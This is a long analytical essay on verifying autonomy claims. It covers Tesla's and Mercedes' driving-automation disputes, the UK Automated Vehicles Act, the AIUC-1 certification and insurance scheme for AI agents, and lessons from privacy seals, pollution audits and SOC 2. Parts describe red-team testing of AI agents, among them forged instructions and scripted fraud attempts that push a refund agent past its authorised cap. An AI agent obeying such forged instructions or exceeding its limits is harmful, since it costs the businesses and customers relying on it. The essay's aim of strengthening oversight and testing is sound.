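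Reports differ on whether Mercedes has abandoned level 3. Perez writes in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company plans to skip level 3 and go on to level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars only after 2030. Auto.cz, drawing on more of the company's statements, reports that Mercedes is still developing a level 3 version for speeds of up to 130 km/h but has given no date. Auto.cz's account is more convincing because the head of driver assistance said in June that Mercedes was not giving up on level 3.

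Meanwhile, Mercedes is promoting a level 2 system that can change lanes, cross junctions and respond to traffic lights in cities, as long as the driver keeps watching. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that the system is due to reach selected owners in California in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027.

Other carmakers reached similar conclusions. BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the 7 Series this year because demand is too weak to make it profitable, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025, according to S&P Global. Neither Mercedes nor BMW cited failed limits or buyers' distrust of the approval as a reason. Verification makes a carmaker's promise credible, but customers can still find that the promise covers too little of their driving to be valuable.

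### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla promised more and left the driver responsible. From May 2021, its website advertised features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars couldn't do this then and still can't, as the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) points out. The DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations of misleading advertising against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023.

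After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge agreed with the DMV. The judge said the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity and called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). The statements were real, but a disclaimer has to correct an impression that the product name has already made. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla in this dispute, reports that Tesla's own survey found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems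 could do.

The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days, which would have stopped Tesla from making or selling cars in California. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV confirmed in February 2026 that it would not suspend either licence. By then, more than four and a half years had passed since the advertisements first appeared.

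Oddly, the ruling against both names also gave customers a stronger reason to buy the product whose name the judge had criticised more harshly. Tesla withdrew Autopilot in the United States and Canada instead of just renaming it, so a buyer who wants the car to steer itself now has to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026) explains.

Sales figures show no sign that buyers have penalized Tesla for exaggerating. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) gives Tesla's own count of paying customers as 1.1 million at the end of 2025 and 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026. Both figures include people who bought the feature outright years ago. The software also improved over the period, and at $99 a month it is cheap to try. A commuter who drives 300 hours a year would pay about $4 an hour, though she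 would still have to watch the road the whole time. The figures don't show that buyers prefer exaggeration to honesty, because buyers may simply prefer a system that helps on every journey to one that frees them from watching the road on a few.

Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the DMV's decision, arguing among other things that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. No ruling had been reported by early December. Tesla has yet to deliver unsupervised driving in customers' own cars and now promises it for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

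Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers seeking refunds sue Tesla as a group. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider. Without a group action, each owner has to decide whether to sue individually over a feature that once cost $8,000.

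In the same month, a court in Seoul rejected refund claims from 88 owners. It held that Tesla had never promised that the Full Self-Driving package would let a car drive without human involvement, according to Realtid's *Domstol*. The two rulings are compatible because the Californian judge was deciding whether a name misled the public, while the Korean court was deciding whether Tesla had broken a contract. A vendor can therefore be found to have advertised misleadingly and still not owe its customers refunds.

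Crashes have been more expensive. In February 2026, a federal judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and Electrek reports that the company has settled at least four other crash cases since the verdict. This fits the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which liability changed sellers' behaviour more than information did. However, this kind of liability applies only after someone has died.

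### When the regulator can refuse

In Europe, Tesla needs approval before it can offer the system. According to Infobae's *Tesla cambió el nombre de su sistema de manejo autónomo en Europa* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after a review of more than 18 months, and other countries could then recognise that approval. At least twelve EU countries now allow the system. EU-wide approval requires the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, and the vote could come in December at the earliest.

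In September, Germany's transport minister negotiated the terms of his support with Tesla, and they agreed that the car may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. It could previously exceed the limit by up to 50% in some conditions, to which France and Sweden had objected. The ministry also called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and by 9 October Tesla was selling the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Germany, whose support Tesla needed, got a new name and a numerical limit within weeks, while California, which had to prove a violation afterwards, took years to get one word removed and another added.

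Approval before sale has weaknesses too. It gives companies a reason to lobby the authority that can block their products. A Reuters investigation cited by Infobae found that Tesla's European campaign relied on its own flawed safety studies, and that Tesla and its online followers put heavy pressure on the Dutch regulator.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts approval, liability and advertising rules in one law. Before authorising a car as self-driving, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. The authorisation specifies the places and circumstances where this applies, which makes the operational design domain a legal boundary. It also names a company responsible for how the car drives. The government can fine that company, or suspend or withdraw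 the authorisation.

In a car that may need to hand back control, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. If the car runs a red light, she commits no offence, and the authorities deal with the company instead. She remains responsible for things like insurance and must take over when the car prompts her. If she doesn't do so within the allowed time, she loses this protection and is responsible for the driving again. An injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

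The Act also creates two marketing offences. One is using protected terms, which later regulations are to list, to market a vehicle that isn't authorised. The other is advertising in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. A system that needs constant supervision can't be authorised, so selling one in Britain as "Full Self-Driving" would be a serious legal risk, even with "(Supervised)" after the name.

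The Act's rules on authorisation, the user-in-charge and marketing have not yet been tested in practice. In 2025, the government said it would implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and bring forward only the permits for automated taxis and buses, to spring 2026. On that timetable, these rules are not yet in force in December 2026.

### From roads to office computers

The British arrangement would suit an AI agent well. An authorisation could cover refunds of up to $100 on one shop's orders. The vendor would be liable for any mistake within those limits, and the shop's staff would be responsible for decisions beyond them. The vendor could not then advertise an agent that works alone while its terms of service leave the customer liable for everything the agent does, which is roughly what Tesla does with its drivers.

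Level 3 also suggests a way to avoid approval requests that nobody reads. A level 2 driver has to watch a system that almost never requires her to intervene, which people do badly for the same reason that users of Claude Code approve dangerous commands. A level 3 system doesn't require her attention until she has to drive. Similarly, the vendor could take responsibility for a list of actions that an agent can take without approval, and the agent would ask a person only about the rest.

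Handing over control should be easier for AI agents than for cars. A car can't safely stop in the fast lane, which is why Regulation 157 needs a ten-second rule and a stopping manoeuvre. An agent that is unsure about a refund can leave it in a queue until morning. The exceptions are jobs that are dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a database.

Specifying the operating domain is much harder for an AI agent than for a car. A motorway has lane markings, a barrier and a speed limit, and the car can measure its own speed and detect rain. Testers can vary the distance and speed of a car that cuts in until they have covered most of the cases that matter. An agent on an office computer reads emails and web pages from strangers, some of whom want to trick it, and no sensor can reliably detect whether a message is honest. The agent may leave the conditions in which it was tested without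 any visible change.

Regulation 157 offers a partial answer because it confines the car to roads, such as motorways, where pedestrians are already kept out, instead of requiring it to cope with them. Similarly, an agent's limits could be enforced outside the model instead of by describing every situation the agent might meet. This helps little when the agent's job is to read whatever it receives.

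AI agents also have no equivalent of type approval, in which an authority checks a design before anyone may sell it. A carmaker may need its approval extended for a software update that affects approved behaviour, but an agent's vendor can usually switch models without any such approval. A voluntary certifier can withdraw its certificate but can't take the agent off the market.

The commercial lesson from Drive Pilot is less discouraging for agents than for cars. Mercedes had to put expensive sensors in every car it equipped, however rarely the owner met a traffic jam. A refund cap is a small piece of software, and a vendor can raise it from $100 to $200 without new hardware. A certified agent can therefore start with a narrow domain and still make money if the tasks in it come up often. Small refunds are frequent, unlike Drive Pilot's conditions of slow motorway traffic in clear daylight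 behind another car.

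## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents joined to insurance

A certificate alone doesn't compensate anyone when the certified product fails, but insurance can. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. According to Fortune (2025), it set out to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents together. Several well-known vendors now hold a certificate under its standard, AIUC-1, and at least one has an accompanying insurance policy. This is the closest thing so far to a working market in checked AI agents. But limits on autonomy are a small part of what AIUC checks, and the user's power to stop the agent is optional.

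### Fifty-one requirements

In July 2026, AIUC sent the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, a *Response to Consultation* that includes the requirements in full. The 51 requirements fall into six domains. Accountability has the most, with 15, which mostly call for documents, such as a plan for handling a security breach or a record of who approved a change of model. Safety has 12, security 10, data and privacy 8, and reliability 4. The society domain has 2, on misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction, and the core evidence for both is test results from the developer of the underlying model.

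Under each requirement, AIUC lists core steps that a vendor "should" take and often supplemental steps that it "may" take. A few entire requirements are optional. The list also depends on the product. ElevenLabs, a certified company that makes AI voices, explains that AIUC fits the controls to each agent's capabilities.

AIUC reviews the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision clarified some requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. An earlier version that Resilient Cyber described had seven requirements on data and privacy, and the July version has an eighth, on leaked passwords and other secrets. Frequent revision is sensible when attackers keep finding new methods, but two certificates from the same year may rest on different requirements, so a buyer should check which release applied.

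### The controls that limit autonomy

Five requirements bear most directly on what an agent may do alone and whether somebody can stop it.

| Requirement | Core evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| B006: prevent unauthorised actions | Technical restrictions on the services an agent can reach, and alerts when it tries to go further | What the agent has authority to do |
| D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | Settings that allow only approved tools and check each request, limits on the rate or value of transactions, and logs | The size of the limits, and whether a person approves sensitive actions |
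| D004: outside testing of tool calls | A third party's report at least every three months, with methods, findings and repairs | How many failures are too many |
| C007: flag high-risk outputs for human review (optional) | Criteria for high risk, and software that detects outputs meeting them | Whether a person actually reviews what the software flags |
| C009: real-time intervention (optional) | A way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent | How quickly the stop must work, and whether anyone tests it |

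AIUC's example for the Financial Stability Board is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company using the agent shows the settings that restrict its tools, along with its transaction limits and the log of its calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent act without authority, reach restricted data and take decisions outside its job. This is a good procedure because it examines the software around the model as well as the model's behaviour. A company that had only instructed its agent not to refund more than $100 would struggle to show the right settings.

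However, D003 requires a limit and lets the vendor choose the amount, so a cap of $10,000 would satisfy it as well as a cap of $100. AIUC-1 also has no autonomy levels, and human approval for sensitive actions is optional, so an agent that consults a person before every refund could hold the same certificate as one that never does.

The vendor also has a lot of influence over the tests. It must draw up a list of its agent's risks, and the tester bases the scope of the tool-call tests on such a list. If the vendor of the refund agent forgets that a customer can claim three $90 refunds on one order, the tester may miss it too. The published requirements don't oblige the tester to add risks of its own, though a good one would. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces an earlier release, D004 is mandatory and the tester's report must contain findings and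 a timetable for repairs. Neither that version nor the July text sets a maximum failure rate. AIUC may apply one when it reviews the report, but a buyer can't find it in the requirements.

AIUC-1 is weakest on stopping the agent. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that staff be able to pause an agent or revoke its powers, and that somebody test whether this works. Its own standard is less strict, since C009 is optional and includes neither a test nor a time limit. The requirements for failure plans mention "system freeze capabilities", but only as an example of an emergency measure. The shop with the refund agent would therefore get decent evidence that its cap exists, some evidence that the cap holds under attack, and possibly none that staff can stop the agent before it has paid out $10,000.

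### From scoping to retest

If the vendor of the refund agent applies for a certificate, it first decides with its auditor which agent to submit and what that agent includes. Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest. But a vendor that mainly wants a badge for its website has a reason to begin with the safest.

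AIUC's staff then examine the vendor's policies and safeguards, point out gaps and help the vendor close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios, including forged instructions and attempts to extract private data. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* describes how AI runs these tests and analyses the results, with people making the final check. The vendor then fixes the problems the tests found.

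The vendor chooses an accredited audit firm, which collects the remaining evidence. Sensiba (2026), one such firm, lists production code, configuration and logs among the things auditors review. The auditor checks all the evidence against the requirements and sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sigman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

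Repairing an agent after a failed test is the most useful result of testing, but it makes a later pass harder to interpret. If a forged note from head office fools the refund agent, the vendor can train it to reject notes from head office and still leave it open to forged notes from the bank. Only new attacks would show whether the repair works beyond the original test. A buyer should therefore ask how many rounds of testing there were and whether the final round used new scenarios.

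The quarterly retest is an improvement on an annual inspection, but it still leaves a gap when the vendor switches models. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must test such a change internally and have a named person approve it. But if the switch comes just after a retest, the outside testers may not test the new model for three months. In that time, a shop that makes 500 refunds a day would make about 45,000 with it. Feng and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which a new model can invalidate the certificate at once. AIUC recommends something closer to their rule to the Financial Stability Board, arguing that banks in the board's member countries should reassess an agent after any material change, including a new model or tool.

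AIUC runs the accreditation of auditors much as it runs certification. Schellman became the first authorised auditor on 3 February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba had provisional accreditation from the summer and became fully accredited in November, after AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, another customer-service platform. Watching an auditor at work is a much better check than reading its application, but AIUC has a stake in how many certificates the auditor helps to produce. An observer without that stake would be better still.

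### The certified products and the first policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers the voice agents its customers use for support, sales and scheduling. ElevenLabs had obtained the certificate after more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). In March, Schellman described the certification of UiPath, which sells office automation. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that its agents for auditors had passed.

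The accounting firm KPMG has since had one of its own agent systems certified. It names Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable as other holders. That is a respectable list for a standard that began in 2025, whereas nobody has issued the autonomy certificates of Feng and colleagues.

Vendors may want the certificate because it saves paperwork, which has little to do with safety. Large companies send their suppliers long security questionnaires. AIUC and Schellman claim in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview, that a 100-page AIUC-1 audit report replaces about 70% of the resulting correspondence. The figure comes from the people selling the audit, but the benefit is plausible. A vendor could recover its costs through quicker sales even if no customer would pay extra for a safer agent. But a lenient audit would save as much paperwork as a strict one as long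 as customers couldn't tell them apart.

Unlike a questionnaire, the insurance offers customers financial protection. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes cover for financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and data leakage. AIUC's announcement describes the insurance more broadly as covering the agents' actions, with the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information.

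It is unclear from these descriptions whether insurance for errors in what an agent tells people also covers breaches of its authority. If the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that she is owed $400 and the shop has to pay, the loss looks like the result of a hallucination. If a fraudster persuades the agent to send $400 when its cap is $100, the agent may not have stated anything false, so whether the policy pays depends on its exact wording. The shop would also need to know whether it can claim itself or whether the policy only protects the vendor against lawsuits.

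### What 5,000 attacks can prove

Suppose an agent resisted all 5,000 simulated attacks. AIUC announced that the tests proved the product's robustness, not that there were zero failures. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in 5,000 attempts is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0006. So even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.06% at the usual 95% confidence, or 600 failures per million attacks.

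That figure applies to actions that resemble the tests. If only one customer in a hundred tries to trick the agent, and honest customers never cause a failure by accident, the bound falls to 6 failures per million requests. A shop with a $100 cap could easily tolerate that rate.

Other considerations raise the bound. The 5,000 attacks cover everything from offensive language to private data, so perhaps only 500 of them try to make the agent misuse its tools. With no failures in 500, the bound for tool misuse is 0.6%, ten times higher. The attacks may also be similar to one another. If they are 100 variations on each of 50 tricks, and all variations on a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the tester learns little more than from 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6%.

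Attackers' attempts also aren't a random sample. At a success rate of 0.06%, a fraudster with a script has an even chance of getting through within about 1,150 attempts. Once he finds a message that works, he can send it again and post it online, and his success rate may then be close to 100%. A limit on attempts per customer would slow him down, and so would a cap in ordinary software that no message can alter. The attack tests are most valuable for checking that such barriers can't be bypassed, and their least reliable use is estimating how often a model will fail.

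The published results are less precise than this arithmetic. KPMG's system went through more than 900 tests, and the firm reported no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. That puts the bound on the rate of serious failures at about 0.33%, or 3,300 per million. But the wording allows for minor failures, and a buyer would have to know how the testers graded them. A tester might grade a $110 refund that gets past a $100 cap as minor, even though it might be serious for a shop that processes thousands of refunds. For each kind of limit, a certificate should give the number of attempts, the number of breaches and the size of the worst breach.

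### One company, several jobs

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard never defines an AI agent. Each vendor can therefore choose which tools and data count as part of its agent. The July requirements still contain no definition, although AIUC proposed a usable one to the Financial Stability Board that month. Even with a definition, a vendor with ten agents could certify only the least risky one. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the agent, model version, tools and data flows they will actually use.

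AIUC similarly told the Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled the product properly. This matters for a platform like ElevenLabs, whose customers run more than three million agents. One customer may use a voice agent to read out opening hours, while another may connect one to a payment system. The platform's certificate is useful to both, but the second customer still has to test the agent it has built.

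Zeltser also worries that vendors choose their auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, so they have some reason to be quick and lenient. AIUC reduces this problem by running the technical tests itself, so a vendor can't pick a tester whose attacks are weaker. But the auditors still judge the settings, code and logs, which are the evidence for the hard limits.

The most serious criticism, made by Zack Korman and reported by Zeltser, is that AIUC's vertical integration creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that they make possible. It also helps vendors prepare for the tests, as Sigman describes, so it may end up judging repairs that its own staff recommended. Auditors of company accounts usually have to avoid this. D004 calls for "expert third parties", and although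 AIUC is separate from the vendor, it is hardly independent of a certificate that it issues itself.

Some customers also have ties to the standard. ElevenLabs describes itself as a technical contributor to it, KPMG is joining the consortium that helps shape it, and Fieldguide sells software that supports AIUC-1 audits. Companies that build agents know a lot about how agents fail, so excluding them would be foolish. But their involvement makes it more important that someone outside this group can overrule AIUC.

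In October 2026 an outside body, the American accountants' professional association (AICPA), announced a joint offering with AIUC. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common audit report on how service companies protect data, as The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains. The partnership gives AIUC-1 some of the accounting profession's credibility. AIUC still seems to control accreditation, because Sensiba called it "the accrediting body" in an announcement two weeks later.

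### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders respond to all this by arguing that their insurance business makes them careful, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. In the podcast interview, AIUC and Schellman call this having "skin in the game". If true, this would be a strong reply, because a certifier that had to pay for every bad certificate would have little reason to issue one, whoever paid its fees.

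But other companies appear to carry much of the risk. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) says AIUC works with some of the largest insurance companies to provide the policies. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and AIUC itself says "leading insurers" offer it. Companies that arrange cover on behalf of insurers usually earn a commission on the premium, while the insurers pay the claims. If AIUC works on those terms, a claim does much more harm to its future business than to its current finances.

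The difference can reverse the decision to certify. Suppose a doubtful agent has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million claim, so the expected loss is $100,000. The vendor would pay $20,000 in testing fees and a $60,000 premium. A certifier that carried the whole risk would collect $80,000 against an expected loss of $100,000, so it would turn the vendor away. A certifier on a 15% commission would collect $29,000 and pay no claims, so it would gain by certifying the agent. If it had to bear a third of any loss, its expected cost would be about $33,000, and it would refuse. These numbers are invented, but they show that AIUC's argument could work if it carried only part of the losses, as long as that part was large enough. A buyer should ask AIUC what percentage it carries.

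The insurers in this example expect to lose $49,000 on the agent, so they have good reason to check AIUC's work. They can demand better tests, raise the premium or stop offering cover. Most of the discipline on AIUC probably comes from them, which may be better than leaving AIUC to discipline itself, since a large insurer can afford experts and has no certificates to sell. But this discipline is slow, because a first year without claims would be very weak evidence that AIUC tests well. Suppose insurers cover 20 agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of a claim per year if it was tested well and a 3% chance if it was tested badly. The chance of a year without any claims is then about 82% with good testing and 54% with bad.

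AIUC also has its reputation to protect, and a young company with one main product could hardly survive a scandal over it. Zeltser's precedent is discouraging, though, because the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis also had reputations to lose, and the companies they rated were paying them.

Some conventional insurers are moving away from AI risk, which could make specialised cover more valuable. In January 2026, the data company Verisk introduced standard wording that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from American general liability policies. These policies mainly cover harms such as injuries, property damage and defamation, so the exclusions would rarely matter to a shop whose AI agent sent a refund to the wrong person. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for professional liability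 and other policies. That could remove the cover a company selling agents would most naturally rely on when a customer sues over an agent's mistake.

If exclusions like these spread, vendors will need policies that explicitly include AI, and insurers may ask for a certificate before issuing them. That would ease a problem in the model by Zhang and colleagues, where good products lose out because too few users understand certification. An insurer can read a 100-page audit report, and it has money at stake if the report is wrong. But it will care mostly about the losses it has agreed to cover. If the policy covers hallucinations and data leaks but not payments beyond the agent's authority, the insurer has little reason to insist on a tested refund cap or a stop button that works within seconds.

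## When the seller pays the certifier: privacy seals, pollution audits and SOC 2

Vendors that want an AIUC-1 certificate choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in most kinds of certification. Under this arrangement, known as seller-pays certification, auditors risk losing clients they refuse to certify. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from two studies, one of privacy seals on websites and the other of pollution audits of Indian factories. They are relevant to AI agents because in both, researchers could compare the certified companies' actual behaviour with what the certificate led people to expect, which nobody is known to have done for certified AI agents.

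### Privacy seals on the wrong websites

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of websites in the United States. Sites that met its privacy rules could pay up to $7,999 a year to display its seal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a new email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

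Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. A user who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman's counts imply that about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A lax test alone wouldn't normally produce this result, because even a weak certificate carries some information if every site applies, but TRUSTe's results depended on which sites chose to apply.

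Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A well-known bookshop might gain $2,000 in sales from it, because its customers already trust it. An unknown site that offers "free" gifts in return for personal data might gain $20,000. If the certifier hardly checks applicants, only the unknown site has a reason to apply.

TRUSTe's checks were not strict. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman found a report of only two revoked certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 user complaints TRUSTe had received since January 2003 led it to require a change, revoke a seal or inspect a site. Edelman points out that a certifier is unlikely to set tough rules when it is paid for each certificate and gets nothing for rejecting an applicant.

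TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a database error had put a third on its list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The objection about privacy has some merit, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what users cared about, not that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard. But Edelman cites a separate study in which LaRose and Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection. Certified sites may also be more complex, which would give them more ways to fail an automated test. When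 Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimated effect shrank but remained statistically significant.

The seal also seems to have deteriorated. Edelman checked TRUSTe's old membership lists and found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members in January 1998. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures are rough, because he had to judge the early members by how they behaved years later, but they are consistent with respectable early members giving a seal its reputation and worse companies later paying to share it. AIUC-1 is still at the early stage, when most of its published holders are well-known firms, so a buyer may not learn much from their quality about the companies that will hold it in 2029.

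In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. According to the FTC's complaint, TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) reports that TRUSTe had also let members describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies.

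TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, according to Keller and Heckman's *TRUSTe Settles Allegations of Deceptive Privacy Seal Compliance Representations*, or less than $200 for each missed check, a small fraction of the top annual fee. The FTC objected that TRUSTe had skipped reviews it had promised. This leaves a gap in the law's protection, because a certifier that promises a superficial review and carries it out on time would be much harder to accuse of deception.

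### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Edelman's comparison can't show whether TRUSTe would have been stricter if someone else had paid it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to answering that question.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, which they buy from a private firm. The written rules include good safeguards. An audit firm may inspect the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams must renew their certification every two years, and the regulator can remove a firm for a false report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random were placed in the new system, and the other 240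 stayed in the
 existing one.

The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
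4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

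Many auditors had probably never taken the samples. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so nobody could do one for 24,000 without losing money. A plant that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for the measurements.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen or paid them than at plants that had, so the new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms. Approving reputable AI auditors and then letting vendors choose among them may therefore not be enough.

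Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system increase the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations.

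Truthful audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Voluntary certifiers of AI agents have no comparable power.

Each plant in the new system was subject to all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. That matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because random assignment costs almost nothing while repeat tests and higher fees are expensive. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks its readings, and an auditor whom plants can choose still benefits from a reputation for leniency. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors by accuracy. Reported pollution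 in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, after falling during the previous year. But the payments started everywhere in the new system at once, so another change that winter could have caused the rise.

Honest audits also cost more. If a repeat visit costs as much as an audit, checking one audit in five adds an average of 9,000 rupees to the 45,000 for each audit, which makes the new system more than twice as expensive as the old one. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. A permanent scheme for AI agents could charge every vendor the same fee, assign a testing company at random and have a second company repeat one test in five.

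Repeating a test should be easier with an agent than with a chimney in one respect, because a vendor can give both testers an identical copy of the agent, while pollution varies from day to day. But disagreements between testers are harder to interpret, because any competent engineer can reproduce a pollution reading, while getting past a refund cap depends on the attacker's ingenuity. If only the second tester finds a way past the cap, the first may have been lazy, corrupt or just less inventive. A scheme would need many repeats before it could fairly dock a tester's pay.

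### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

AI vendors already show buyers reports from auditors that the vendors chose and paid. The most common in the United States is the SOC 2 report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* explains that it evaluates a company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. It is an accounting firm's opinion, not a certificate. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over several months.

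The company writes a description of its systems and lists its controls. The auditor must then design the tests, run them and write the conclusions. This division of labour makes the report more than the company's own declaration.

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent requires a second engineer to approve every change to its software. An auditor might check 25 recent changes for these approvals. This is useful to the shop because it reduces the chance that one careless employee removes the $100 cap. But the auditor doesn't have to ask the agent for a $140 refund to see whether the cap works. The auditor would have to test the cap if the vendor listed it as a control, which a standard SOC 2 report doesn't require.

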